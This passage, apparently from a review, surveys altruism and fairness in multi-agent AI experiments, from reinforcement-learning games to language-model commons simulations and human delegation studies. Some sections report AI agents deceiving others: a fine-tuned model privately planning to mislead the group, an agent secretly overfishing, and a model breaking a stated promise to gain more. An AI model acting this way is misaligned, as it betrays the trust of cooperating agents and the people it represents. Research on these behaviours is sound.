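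(α × own^ρ + (1 − α) × other^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where "own" and "other" are the two agents' future rewards. The selfishness coefficient α runs from 0 to 1. The fairness coefficient ρ is at most 1, and lower values mean more concern for equality.

With α at 1/2, an even split of 5 and 5 is worth 5 for any ρ. A split of 8 and 2 is also worth 5 if ρ is 1, because the formula is then a plain average. At ρ = 0.5 the uneven split is worth 4.5. As ρ approaches 0, its value approaches 4, the square root of 8 × 2, which is its value under proportional fairness. At ρ = −1 it is worth 3.2, and as ρ falls further its value approaches 2, the smaller of the two rewards.

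Wei and colleagues searched over both coefficients and chose α = 0.3 for both games. This goes beyond full altruism, which is α = 1/2 for two agents. Each agent weights the other's reward more than twice as heavily as its own, so no value of a corresponds to this setting.

In this harder version of Cleanup, half of all cleaning attempts fail. The table shows averages over ten runs with ρ = 0.2. Both equality measures range from 0, when one agent gets all the reward or does all the cleaning, to 1, when the two agents share the reward or the cleaning equally.

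| Agents | Total reward per step | Equality of reward | Cleaning actions per step | Equality of cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0 |
| Full altruists, plain sum | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0 |
| Averse to inequity | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Altruism and fairness combined | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.74 |

Moving from selfishness to full altruism raised the total reward by half but left one agent with almost nothing. In all ten runs, one full altruist did the cleaning and the other ate the apples. With the combined objective, both agents cleaned regularly in nine of the ten runs. They cleaned only slightly more in total than the full altruists but earned 72% more, probably because one agent can't eat apples as fast as a clean river produces them.

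In Cleanup, as agents became more altruistic (α fell from 0.9 to 0.1), they cleaned more and at first shared the work more evenly. At the lowest values of α, equality of both reward and cleaning fell sharply, presumably because agents that care almost only about each other have little reason to eat apples themselves. Giving fairness more weight by lowering ρ from 1 to −0.2 left the amount of cleaning about the same but divided both the work and the apples more evenly.

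In Harvest, total reward per step was 0.72 with the combined objective (ρ = 0.6), 0.58 for full altruists with the plain sum, 0.49 for selfish agents and 0.43 for inequity-averse agents. Equality was at least 0.88 in all four cases. Harvest has no separate job like cleaning, so two agents can easily end up equal, even if both overharvest. Altruism was therefore the coefficient that mattered. In a test with five agents, changing ρ from 1 to −1 made no significant difference, and even ρ = −10 only partly prevented the decline in the harvest.

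The Harvest comparison used a single random seed, so the differences between methods could be partly due to chance. In both games, the combined objective also differed from the plain sum in two ways, because the agents put more weight on both each other and equality. The separate tests of α and ρ are therefore better evidence of what each one does.

### Who ends up cleaning

Benevolent agents trained for longer than those of Xu and colleagues can produce a lot and still divide it very unevenly. Mohamed and colleagues trained groups of five in Cleanup for five million steps, with a full view of the map, and evaluated each method on eight new runs. The most productive agents added a multiple of the others' average running total to their own reward. Together they ate 1,530 apples per episode, but the poorest agent earned nothing. The two poorest did 96% of the cleaning, and the richest ate a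 third of the apples.

Mohamed and colleagues also report Nash welfare, essentially the geometric mean of the agents' rewards, which ranks outcomes much as proportional fairness does. It equals the average reward when all agents earn the same and falls towards zero when any agent gets nothing. The benevolent group averaged about 300 apples per agent, but its Nash welfare was only 70.

The agents in another group were averse to inequity but also took into account what each agent could expect to earn next, so they no longer treated a cleaner as poor just before the apples grew. This group reached a Nash welfare of 270 and produced only 12% fewer apples in total. Each agent ate about a fifth of the apples and did about a fifth of the cleaning.

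The agents also didn't observe one another's rewards. Each learned to predict its own reward and used this to estimate what it would have earned in another agent's place. This makes the result more relevant to programs from different companies, which may have no reason to report their rewards to one another. But when agents could see only part of the map, cooperation among the inequity-averse agents collapsed because their estimates of future earnings became misleading.

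Which method did best depended on the measure. Of all the settings Mohamed and colleagues tried in Cleanup, total reward was highest in one where agents used the others' true rewards, but Nash welfare was highest in one where they used their own estimates of those rewards. In Harvest, benevolent agents that knew the true rewards produced extra apples, but almost all of these went to one agent.

### Counting apples before or after sharing

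An agent that always cleans isn't necessarily badly off if the others share their rewards with it. In one Cleanup run by Willis and colleagues, an agent learned to clean full-time and ate no apples, but it received part of the reward for every apple the others ate. Suppose each of the other six eats 100 apples, and every agent keeps a quarter of its reward and divides the rest equally among the others (a = 1/2). The cleaner then receives 75 and each harvester ends up with 87.5. The Gini coefficient is 0.14 for apples eaten and 0.02 for rewards after sharing.

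If the agents have an altruism setting of 1/2 instead of sharing profits, they behave the same way, but they transfer nothing to each other and the cleaner's owner gets no apples. Profit-sharing and built-in altruism can therefore lead to the same choices but very different degrees of fairness.

Kim and Sycara (2025) argue in *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* for counting only what agents earn from the task itself, since shared rewards may exist only inside the training procedure. They warn that training on the group's return makes the problem worse by encouraging some agents to clean all the time.

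In their method, an agent's level of altruism can change with each update. The agent calculates which direction of policy change would raise its own return and which would raise the group's average. If the two directions are compatible, it follows a weighted mix of them. If they conflict, an agent that earns less than the average follows its own direction, minus the component that would lower the group's return. An agent that earns more than the average follows the group's direction, minus the component that would lower its own return.

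Suppose a policy has two adjustable numbers. The agent's own return rises fastest in the direction (1, 0), and the group's in the direction (−1, 1). These directions conflict because the first number increases in one and decreases in the other. An agent below the average moves in the direction (0.5, 0.5), which raises its own return and, for a small step, leaves the group's return unchanged.

Kim and Sycara prove that, under certain assumptions, neither an agent's own return nor the group's average return falls, and the gap between them closes. The proof that neither return falls covers only a single agent's update. When all agents learn at once, one agent's update does not lower its own return or the average, but it can lower another agent's return. In experiments on Cleanup, Harvest and a coin-collecting game, Kim and Sycara report higher social welfare than with competing methods, while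 maintaining fairness.

### Selfishness, total welfare and equality in one federation

In *Beyond Mandatory Federations* (2025), Dong, Li and colleagues combine three goals, which they call egoism, utilitarianism and egalitarianism. Egoism is the agent's own reward, utilitarianism is the average reward across agents, and egalitarianism is the negative of the variance in agents' rewards at each step.

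The agents use federated learning instead of mixing rewards. Each agent trains its own policy and sends the policy's parameters to a common pool. The pool maintains one policy for the average reward and one for equality, and each participating agent's policy moves partly towards both. In the main experiments, the pull had a strength of 1 towards the average-reward policy and 0.1 towards the equality policy. If these strengths were weights on rewards, a strength of 1 on the average would correspond to only a = 1/6 for five agents. But pulling policies together is a different mechanism that makes the agents more alike, so it probably discourages them from splitting into cleaners and eaters.

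Dong and colleagues let agents decide whether to join a federation. In Cleanup and Harvest with three and five agents, both of their voluntary schemes achieved higher total rewards than the methods they were compared with, including inequity aversion and training on the average reward. Rewards were also about as even as in a compulsory federation, measured by the standard deviation divided by the mean. In three simpler allocation games, agents that stayed out of the federation earned less than those that joined. Dong and colleagues didn't systematically vary how much weight agents put on the group, so their experiments don't show how much is best.

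Their definition of equality is also stricter than it needs to be. If one of five agents eats an apple, the rewards at that step have a mean of 0.2 and a variance of 0.16. The penalty is the same whoever eats, so five agents who take turns and end up with equal totals still incur it for every apple, and can avoid it only by eating at the same moment.

Learning to take turns is difficult. Mohamed and colleagues tested it in a game called Escape Room, where each agent can pull a lever and lose 1 point or wait at a door. With five agents, the door opens if at least three pull the lever, and everyone at the door then gains 10 points. The best possible total is 17, with two agents escaping and three pulling the lever. Every method that reached an escape left the same agents at the lever in every episode. Agents did share the lever when they kept a record of past earnings and gave less weight to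 their own gains after being ahead. But they achieved only about a quarter of the best total, because they had no information about whose turn it was.

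## Experiments with language model agents sharing a resource

A language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, writes text in response to instructions called a prompt. Researchers can have it play a fishing game by describing the lake and asking how much it will catch. Unlike the learning agents in Cleanup and Harvest, it doesn't maximise a reward that contains the altruism level a as a number. How far it acts for the group's benefit depends on its training, on an instruction to act selfishly or altruistically, or on a personality that the prompt assigns. Researchers can still calculate how high a would have to be for an agent to cooperate in a given game, but the model has no value of a to compare with that threshold.

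### One month at the lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim (Governance of the Commons Simulation), which several later experiments adapt. Five agents, all running the same language model, catch fish from a shared lake that holds up to 100 tons. Each simulated month has four steps.

1. Each agent privately decides how many tons to catch.
2. The simulator carries out all the catches at once and announces what each agent took.
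3. The agents discuss the results freely and may agree on a limit.
4. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tons, and the next month begins. If fewer than 5 tons remain, the stock has collapsed for good.

If each agent catches 10 tons, 50 remain and grow back to 100. The group can therefore sustainably catch at most 120 tons per agent over the 12 months of the game. The pasture version works the same way. Shepherds decide how many sheep to put on 100 hectares of grass, each sheep eats one hectare a month, and the remaining grass doubles. In a third version, factories pollute a river.

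Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models, with five runs in each of the three versions. Equality is again 1 minus the Gini coefficient, calculated here from the agents' total catches. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | Runs that lasted 12 months | Catch per agent | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% | 66 | 0.94 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 47% | 59 | 0.91 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 40% | 62 | 0.94 |
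| GPT-4 | 7% | 32 | 0.91 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0% | 20 | 0.91 |

The GPT-4o agents had the best survival rate but caught only 55% of the sustainable maximum. The Llama agents used up the resource in the first month but divided it almost as evenly as the GPT-4o agents did. High equality in these games can therefore mean that everyone overfished by the same amount.

### Selfishness or miscalculation

Even a purely selfish agent that thinks ahead has a reason to keep fish in the lake, so a collapse doesn't prove that the agents lacked altruism. Piatti and colleagues asked each model to choose a catch without a group. The models chose a sustainable amount at most 30% of the time, and differences in how often they did so accounted for 92% of the variation in survival time between models.

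The researchers also added one sentence to each agent's memory, stating the most each agent could catch without shrinking the stock if everyone caught the same amount. Survival time rose by four months on average, and the catch by 29 tons per agent. The sentence mostly supplies a calculation that the agents had failed to make, though it may also suggest a norm. Discussion also reduced overuse, which was 22% higher without it among the models that had sometimes succeeded.

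*Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) describes a similar failure among four agents that share a renewable reserve. The agents have spare electricity by day and unmet demand at night. Each aims to maintain its own supply, and none is told to protect the reserve. They overused it even though they could have sustained it while pursuing their own long-term interest.

Newer experiments report much better survival, partly because the games differ. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026), four agents drew on a pool of $120 that doubled each round up to its original size. GPT-5, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3 and Llama-3.3-70B kept the pool going for 12 rounds in all five runs, while o4-mini did so in two. GPT-4o's survival rate in GovSim was only 53%, so progress in the model can't explain its perfect score here.

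Borah's payoffs make restraint easier. An agent earns one point for every $3 it takes, and every agent earns a quarter of a point for each dollar left in the pool. Taking another $3 therefore raises the agent's score by 0.25 points but lowers the group's total by 2. By the switching rule, an altruism level of 1/9 is enough to stop the agent from taking it, even if the agent ignores later rounds.

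These payoffs also make Borah's efficiency measure misleading. It rises as agents take more, up to the sustainable limit, although the group would earn the most, 1,440 points, by taking nothing. GPT-5 agents scored a perfect 1 for efficiency but earned 925 points, fewer than the 1,052 earned by GPT-4o agents, which scored 0.81.

Agents that showed restraint as equals did not always do so when one of them had more power. When one agent could move last and take everything the others left, GPT-5 groups lasted 3.8 rounds on average and never reached the twelfth, while GPT-4o groups still reached it in every run.

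### Models that reason before they act

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, with ordinary models in a public goods game with seven agents and 15 rounds. Each agent received 20 tokens per round to keep or contribute, and contributions were multiplied by 1.6. Agents could also join a group whose members reward and punish one another. Without rewards and punishments, full contribution by all seven agents would be stable only if a were at least 0.56.

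Over five runs, Llama-3.3-70B agents contributed an average of 18.7 tokens and GPT-4o agents 13.7, while agents running the reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.4. The o1-mini agents gave 5 tokens or fewer in 69% of cases. Two other reasoning models, o1-preview and o3-mini at its highest setting, were run only once each.

Agents that contributed more didn't always earn more. Agents earn 40 tokens per round if nobody contributes and 52 if everyone contributes fully. Llama agents were more generous than GPT-4o agents but earned less, 46.8 tokens compared with 48.1. Punishment probably explains the difference, since it takes one token from the punisher and three from the target. In its single run, o3-mini at the highest setting contributed 12.6 tokens but earned only 37.0, less than if nobody had contributed or punished.

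*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) reports the same tendency in groups of four that mixed GPT-4o with the reasoning model o1. Reasoning lowered cooperation and the group's earnings, even when only some members were reasoning models.

Reasoning does not always harm a group. The reasoning model o3 never exhausted Borah's pool when power was equal. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, tested seven models in a fishery and found that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 lasted longest when fish regrew quickly. This is probably because reasoning helps agents find their own best choice, which depends on the game. An agent that empties a lake loses its future catch, but one that withholds a token from a common pot comes out ahead unless others respond. This explanation is incomplete,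 however, because o4-mini, also a reasoning model, often exhausted Borah's pool.

### Personalities in graded steps

The I-EPOS simulations raise a whole group's altruism in small steps, but none of these experiments does this with a group harvesting a renewable stock. Three come close by assigning agents a social value orientation, an angle that increases with concern for others.

*Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (Saponara, Abels and colleagues, 2026) uses the finest scale of altruism, with 56 profiles taken from human players. In its game, two players take turns deciding whether to stop or pass. The pot starts at 40 and grows by 40 with each pass, and whoever stops takes three quarters of it. The first player can stop immediately and take 30, leaving 10 for the second. If the first player passes and the second then stops, the first gets 20 and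 the second gets 60.

Passing at that point lowers the first player's payoff by 10 and raises the other's by 50, so an agent that expects the other to stop next should pass if a is at least 0.2. This threshold rises to 0.43, 0.56, 0.64 and 0.69 over the next four turns. For two players, angles of 8 and 35 degrees, both common in the human sample, correspond to a = 0.14 and a = 0.70. An agent that applied these values literally would stop at once at 8 degrees and pass on all five turns at 35 degrees.

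The eight models broadly followed this pattern. Agents with more prosocial profiles were less likely to stop, and the probability of stopping mostly rose as the game went on. Each pass increased the total but didn't make the division fairer in relative terms, because the Gini coefficient is 0.25 whenever a player stops. The absolute gap between the players' payoffs grows from 20 on the first turn to 120 on the sixth.

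In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments*, Slumbers, Leibo and Janssen (2025) used Port of Mars, a game in which five members of a settlement must maintain shared equipment while collecting points for themselves. Each group contained agents at −15, 0, 15, 30 and 60 degrees, all running Gemini 1.5 Flash. At −15 degrees, an agent prefers others to do worse. In a group of five, even 60 degrees corresponds to only a = 0.43.

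The settlement survived in 81% of games, and in 71% when the agents couldn't talk. The agent at 60 degrees spent about 7 units of time per round on maintenance and finished with 4 points, while the one at −15 degrees spent 3 and finished with 10. The most altruistic agents therefore did much of the work that kept the settlement going and ended up with the fewest points. When Slumbers and colleagues included angles down to −30 degrees, groups spent less time on maintenance and had more unequal scores. Their average scores were often lower too, because everyone loses all their points if the settlement fails.

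*Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) varies only the leader's personality. The leader proposes a harvesting policy to the other agents, who have neutral personalities. The table gives averages over ten runs with eight GPT-4o agents, who were instructed to be truthful and harvested for up to six rounds.

| Leader's personality | Runs that lasted | Total catch | Equality | Leader's catch per round |
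|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive | 0% | 101 | 0.78 | 34.7 |
| Individualistic | 40% | 165 | 0.76 | 9.1 |
| Prosocial | 90% | 221 | 0.97 | 4.9 |
| Altruistic | 80% | 182 | 0.90 | 3.0 |
| No leader | 0% | 118 | 0.76 | |

Groups with a prosocial leader did best on all three measures. The altruistic leader took only 3.0 units per round when about 6.25 would have been sustainable, which left fish unused and made the catches less equal. Prosocial leaders also did better than altruistic ones in groups of 20 GPT-4.1 agents. But when the prompt allowed eight GPT-4o agents to deceive each other, the total catch was almost the same under both types of leader (197 and 192), and more groups survived under the altruistic one. With ten runs per setting, the difference in survival is uncertain.

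Altruistic leaders did worse still in Port of Mars, where survival fell as the leader's angle rose. Every Port of Mars group has the same mix of personalities, and the altruist already contributes nearly all it can, so making it leader adds little. A selfish leader can persuade the others to contribute more while contributing little itself. In the fishery of Faulkner and colleagues, by contrast, a selfish leader uses its position to take fish.

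Too much restraint was also dangerous for Gupta and colleagues' agents, which had to eat every round and could starve. Each agent started with a norm, such as preserving the lake for future generations (altruistic) or maximising its own catch (selfish). When fish regrew slowly, groups of larger models survived longer if they started altruistic. When fish regrew quickly, groups of smaller models often survived longer if they started selfish, because altruists sometimes caught too little to live on. In the fast-regrowth experiments, with ten runs per condition, the choice of model accounted for 28% of the variation in survival time and the starting norm for only 2%.

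### Groups with a few selfish members

One selfish agent can severely damage a shared resource. Piatti and colleagues ran four GPT-4o agents in GovSim for three simulated months, then added a newcomer whose only goal was its own profit. Compared with runs without a newcomer, survival fell from 53% to 33%, the average catch from 66 to 35, and equality from 0.94 to 0.72. *The Subtle Art of Defection* (2025) also describes a fishery that collapses because one agent secretly overfishes while the others cooperate.

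The selfish agents in those experiments were instructed to be selfish. Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, instead changed the model's disposition by training copies of Qwen3-32B on invented articles and reports about people who use AI. In one set the users mostly wanted to help others, and in another they mostly wanted to exploit others.

Kumar and colleagues then placed one trained copy among four agents that normally sustained their resource. With a copy trained on the antisocial set, none of 15 groups reached the twelfth month. In all 15 runs, the trained agent privately planned in the first month to mislead the others. With a copy trained on the prosocial set, 14 of 15 groups lasted.

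The training changed both how the agents treated people and what they expected of them, so this kind of trained disposition covers much more than how heavily an agent weighs the group's result. The antisocial training also made the model distrustful in games about money and worsened its scores on general tests of alignment.

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, varied the share of selfish agents in a group from none to all. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write selfish or collective strategies and then turn each one into code. Groups of 4 to 256 of these programs played three games of 20 rounds each, with 200 random groups for each mix of selfish and collective programs.

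In the public goods game, welfare collapsed for the Claude and GPT strategies when around 40% of the strategies were collective. Gemini's strategies did well even when all of them were selfish. But in a game with a renewable resource, 64 collective Gemini strategies achieved only half of the possible welfare.

The third game shows how an instruction to be collective differs from a high value of a. The group avoids a disaster if at least half its members contribute, and any further contribution is wasted. Welfare peaked when about half the strategies were collective, because groups with more collective strategies contributed more than necessary. An agent at a = 1 that knew the threshold had been met would withhold its contribution, since that would raise the group's total.

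Willis and colleagues also simulated 512 users who could copy the model and attitude of someone earning more. The table shows the final state of the populations, averaged over 100 runs. Welfare is scaled so that 0% is the worst possible total and 100% is the best.

| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
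| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Avoiding a disaster | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Renewable resource | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

Small groups sometimes consist entirely of collective agents by chance, and those agents can earn enough for others to imitate them. This almost never happens in a group of 64, so selfish users usually earn more than the collective users around them. Willis and colleagues measured the group's total earnings but not how evenly its members shared them.

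### How far to trust an assigned disposition

Because results could depend on a single word in the prompt, Willis and colleagues used four synonyms for each attitude, such as "altruistic" and "benevolent" for the collective one. Synonyms for the same attitude produced similar strategies, except for "collective" in the resource game. *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society* (2025) likewise found that models divided into egoistic and altruistic types, and that this division remained under every variation of the prompt.

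Questionnaires are less reliable. Saponara and colleagues measured the models' own orientation with a standard test and found that it shifted when they reversed the order of the answers. GPT-5.4 came out as selfish when choosing for itself and prosocial when predicting what a person would choose. The measured orientation also didn't predict how a model played without an assigned profile. A model's default behaviour can also change quickly between versions. GPT-5.1 always passed when the last turn offered an equal split, but GPT-5.4, released less than six months later, always stopped from the third turn on.

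An agent can also act out a personality without understanding the game. GPT-5.4 Mini scored below 23% on a comprehension test, yet when assigned personality profiles, it came closest of all eight models to human play in the version with an equal split. It may have learned from its training text that generous people pass, but not what passing achieves.

A model might recognise a textbook dilemma and repeat the textbook answer. Slumbers and colleagues chose Port of Mars because little has been written about it, and Gupta and colleagues didn't tell agents how actions affected payoffs. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues retold their game as a story for Llama-3.3-70B and o1-mini, and the contrast between cooperation and free-riding largely remained. These precautions don't rule out recognition, but together they make it less likely that the results come only from familiar wording.

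Assigned personalities may also exaggerate differences between people. In Port of Mars, agents described as community-minded spent about twice as much on maintenance as those described as individualists, whereas human players with these outlooks differed little in their spending.

There is little evidence on whether an agent's assigned personality lasts over many rounds. Faulkner and colleagues repeat the personality in every prompt, and Willis and colleagues fix each strategy in code before play begins, so neither experiment can show whether it would fade. In one GovSim run, the selfish newcomer took a large catch at first but cut back after the others objected, which suggests that discussion can override an instruction to be selfish.

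Agents' statements in a discussion are a poor measure of their disposition. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), three agents share a lake that can support a total catch of 9 fish. A Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent said it would take none and then took 5, reasoning that the others had caught nothing and the lake was safe. In another case, the same model said it would take 2 and took none because it didn't trust the others to stay within the limit. Both agents broke a promise without harming the lake, but only the first did so to gain more for itself.

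## Experiments with people and with the agents they instruct

Many of the agents in the simulations act for someone. A household that finds its scheduling program too generous can change the setting or switch the program off, so the program can use only an altruism level a that the household will accept. The simulations often assume high levels of altruism. Simulated cars in Manhattan and Duluth made faster trips only at a = 1, and a hard cap on households' discomfort did as much damage as an average 44% shift towards selfishness. Experiments with people give some idea of how realistic such levels are.

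### How much people care about a stranger

Social value orientation, which some experiments assign to language models as an angle, began as a measure of people. *Measuring Social Value Orientation* (Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf, 2011) introduced the slider measure, the version that most of the studies below use. A participant makes six choices, each among nine ways of dividing money or points with an anonymous stranger. In an example from *Cooperation across multiple game theoretical paradigms is increased by fear*, one option gives the participant 100 and the stranger 50, and another gives each of them 85. A participant who chooses 85 each gives up 15 so that the stranger gains 35, which requires an a of at least 15/35, or about 0.43.

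To find the angle φ, researchers average the six choices and calculate

tan φ = (average for the other − 50) / (average for oneself − 50).

Someone who averages 80 for each has an angle of 45 degrees, which between two people means a = 1.

*Future of nature, our future* measured 150 people in Poland and 151 in Sweden.

| Type | Angle | a between two people | Poland | Sweden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
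| Competitive | below −12.04° | below −0.21 | 0% | 1.3% |
| Individualistic | −12.04° to 22.45° | −0.21 to 0.41 | 22.0% | 13.9% |
| Prosocial | 22.45° to 57.15° | 0.41 to 1.55 | 77.3% | 83.4% |
| Altruistic | above 57.15° | above 1.55 | 0.7% | 1.3% |

Average angles vary between samples. The 63 adult volunteers in *Personal Values Associated with Prosocial Decisions* averaged 29.88 degrees (a = 0.57), and the participants in *Accounting the Role of Prosociality in the Disjunction Effect* (2026) averaged 20.86 degrees (a = 0.38). Neither sample is large or represents a whole population.

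The conversion to a is also rough. A person who followed the formula exactly would choose one end of nearly every slider and score about 37 degrees at any a between 0.43 and 1. An average of 30 degrees therefore probably comes from people with quite different levels of altruism. People may also choose 85 each because they like equality, which is a concern for fairness rather than altruism.

A larger uncertainty is how concern for one stranger extends to a group. A person at 29.88 degrees may give each of the other members a weight of 0.57, or may divide that weight among them, so that *a* is about 0.14 in a group of five and 0.0006 in a group of a thousand. The slider can't show which, because it involves only one other person.

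A full altruist in congestion theory would score 45 degrees, which is within the normal human range. A full altruist in I-EPOS ignores its own cost, so it would always give the stranger as much as possible and score the maximum, 61.39 degrees. Only three of the 301 Poles and Swedes scored above 57.15. Few owners would therefore choose the setting that made trips faster in Manhattan and Duluth if they knew what it meant.

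### Drivers asked to take a slower route

Navigation services normally show each driver the fastest route. A "social" routing service would instead ask some drivers to take a slower one so that traffic as a whole moves faster. TU Delft's *How do Royal Dutch Touring Club ANWB panellists feel about social routing* describes a survey of 500 members of a Dutch motoring club about the idea that motorists should make a short detour once a week. Six in ten said they were willing to drive a slightly longer route, but this is a modest sacrifice, and they could agree to it in the survey without having to make it.

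*Travelers' compliance with social routing advice* (Van Essen, Thomas and colleagues, 2018) compares the routes travellers choose on paper, in a stated-choice experiment, with the real choices recorded in a second experiment. Travellers sometimes accept a detour that benefits others, mainly if it adds little travel time. They are also more willing if the message is about congestion rather than safety or the environment, if they are cooperative by disposition, and if they aren't choosing out of habit.

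The effect of the detour's length fits the formula for a, since a driver who loses more time needs more altruism to accept the detour. The effects of wording and habit don't fit it, because neither changes anyone's travel time. A single value of a for each driver can therefore predict compliance only roughly.

Klein and Ben-Elia (2018), in *Emergence of cooperative route-choice*, studied how cooperation develops among self-interested participants who chose between two routes in a laboratory. An information system recommended routes that together would minimise total travel time. In other laboratory games without such advice, people at first settled into the selfish equilibrium, with equal travel times. After many rounds, some learned to take turns on the faster road.

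Taking turns makes a request to take the longer route much easier to accept. In the two-route simulation by Jamróz and colleagues, people who always took the long route for the group's sake would lose 2.4 minutes per trip compared with selfish routing. If everyone took it on four days in ten, each driver would save 1.6 minutes on average. A routing service can track whose turn it is, which the learning agents in Escape Room could not do.

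### Programming a car in advance

In 2019 de Melo, Marsella and Gratch published five experiments on whether people act differently when they act through a machine. The Army Research Laboratory's *Pre-programming autonomous machines promotes selfless decision-making* (2019) reports a total of 1,225 volunteers and quotes Gratch as saying he had expected machines to make people more selfish.

Pacific Standard's *Will Autonomous Vehicles Make Us Better People?* describes an experiment in which 96 Americans played in groups of four. Each player decided ten times whether to turn on the air conditioning when their car stopped, which would make them more comfortable but harm the environment. Half decided in the moment and half programmed the car beforehand. Those who programmed it left the air conditioning off significantly more often, and the difference didn't depend on their social value orientation.

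The researchers' explanation is that an immediate reward is less tempting when people decide in advance. The science journalist Nick Carne, in *User-programmed autonomous vehicles favour cooperation over competition*, reports that the effect also appeared in an abstract dilemma without cars and persisted when participants could reprogram the car during the game. The effect therefore doesn't require a binding commitment, and it may not require a machine either. In a related bargaining study by de Melo and colleagues, people became just as fair when they wrote down in advance what they would do in every possible situation.

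*The Influence of Automation and Culture on Human Cooperation* found that Chinese participants also cooperated more when they programmed a vehicle. In one version, the system made initial decisions that participants could change. The more cooperative the initial decisions were, the more cooperative the final ones were. A manufacturer's default setting could therefore affect how cooperative owners' final settings are.

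### Agents that contribute to a shared target

Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2022), in *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, used a game in which six players start with 40 units each and can contribute 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If the group's contributions reach 120, everyone keeps what they have left. Otherwise there is a 90% chance that everyone loses it.

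Some participants chose one of five ready-made agents to play for them, and others configured their own. Each ready-made agent either contributed a fixed amount every round (0, 2 or 4) or responded to the others' contributions. These agents were named only by letters, so their names did not suggest how generous they were.

| Who played | Groups | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| People directly | 12 | 66.7% |
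| Ready-made agents | 15 | 87% |
| Agents that participants configured | 8 | 87.5% |
| Three people and three agents | 16 | 68.8% |

In total, 20 of the 23 groups that delegated succeeded, compared with 8 of the 12 that played directly. With so few groups, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in favour of delegation about one time in six. The direct players also came from an earlier experiment. Payoffs varied more among the participants who delegated.

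To succeed in this game, groups need to coordinate and trust each other at least as much as they need to be generous. If everyone contributes 20, each player keeps 20 for certain. A player who instead contributed nothing would have a 10% chance of keeping 40, an average of 4, so reaching the target is stable even at a = 0. It is also stable for everyone to contribute nothing, because no player can reach 120 alone.

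*Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger experiment with 460 people in groups of four. The target was 80 and the risk of loss only 50%. A group that reached the target exactly kept 80 in total, and a group that contributed nothing had an even chance of keeping 160, so both outcomes were worth 80 on average.

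Delegating to agents made people contribute in more rounds. When players could contribute only 0, 2 or 4, groups with agents also gave more in total than groups that played directly, averaging 91.78 in the first game. When players could also contribute 1 or 3, the totals didn't differ significantly, but 91% of the groups that played directly reached the target, compared with about half of the groups with agents. Across both versions, 42 of 71 groups with agents reached the target in the first game, compared with 37 of 44 groups that played directly.

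The agents failed because their contributions were imprecise. People who played directly could see how much was still needed and adjust, but an agent followed its program to the end. Some groups with agents gave far too much and others gave slightly too little, and in this game falling short by one unit is as bad as falling short by 80. Contributions within these groups were also less equal. Higher contributions therefore came with more waste and unfairness, much as the simulated altruists overshot when they couldn't coordinate.

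### Delegating to language models

The newest results are less favourable to delegation. RC Trust's *When cooperation is handed to an algorithm* (2026) describes Terrucha and Köbis's first findings from a preregistered programme designed for 3,200 participants. People either decided for themselves or instructed an agent by writing rules, setting goals, selecting training data or writing a prompt for a language model. Delegation made them more generous in the dictator game, where one person decides how to split money with another, but less cooperative in the prisoner's dilemma, the snowdrift game (also called chicken) and the stag hunt.

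The stag hunt is the most informative of these games because both players do best if both cooperate, so even a selfish player will cooperate with someone they trust. Lower cooperation there suggests that people expected less cooperation from the other player, while the dictator game suggests that they cared more about the other player, or at least no less. On this reading, delegation increases generosity but reduces trust. This doesn't explain why de Melo and colleagues found more cooperation in a four-player dilemma, although ten rounds of play may have helped build trust in their experiments.

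The form of the instruction also matters. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) gave people an incentive to cheat through a machine. Participants asked for more cheating when they could set a high-level goal or pick training data than when they had to state exactly what the machine should do. An altruism setting is also a high-level goal, so an owner who would hesitate to write "take my neighbour's share" might not hesitate to move a slider towards "save money".

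Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) found that people were less fair, trusting and cooperative in two-player games when ChatGPT decided for their partner, but not when they were unsure whether they faced a person or ChatGPT.

Making agents more altruistic isn't enough to get people to cooperate with them as they would with other people. In an experiment reported in *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (2024), 1,152 people played social dilemmas with language model agents that were selfish, cooperative or fair. The study appeared in a journal in 2026 as *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly but not when acting selfishly or altruistically*. Only the fair agents drew as much cooperation as human partners did, though they occasionally broke promises, as people do. An agent that always cooperates gives a selfish partner no reason to do the same,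 so its owner may get nothing in return for its generosity.

Automation can weaken cooperation between the people who use it. In *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans* (Shirado et al., 2023), 150 pairs of people remotely steered robot cars in a game where one driver in each pair had to give way. Automatic braking made drivers give way more often, but automatic steering, which did the coordinating for them, suppressed the habit of returning favours.

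### Whether unequal burdens make people withdraw

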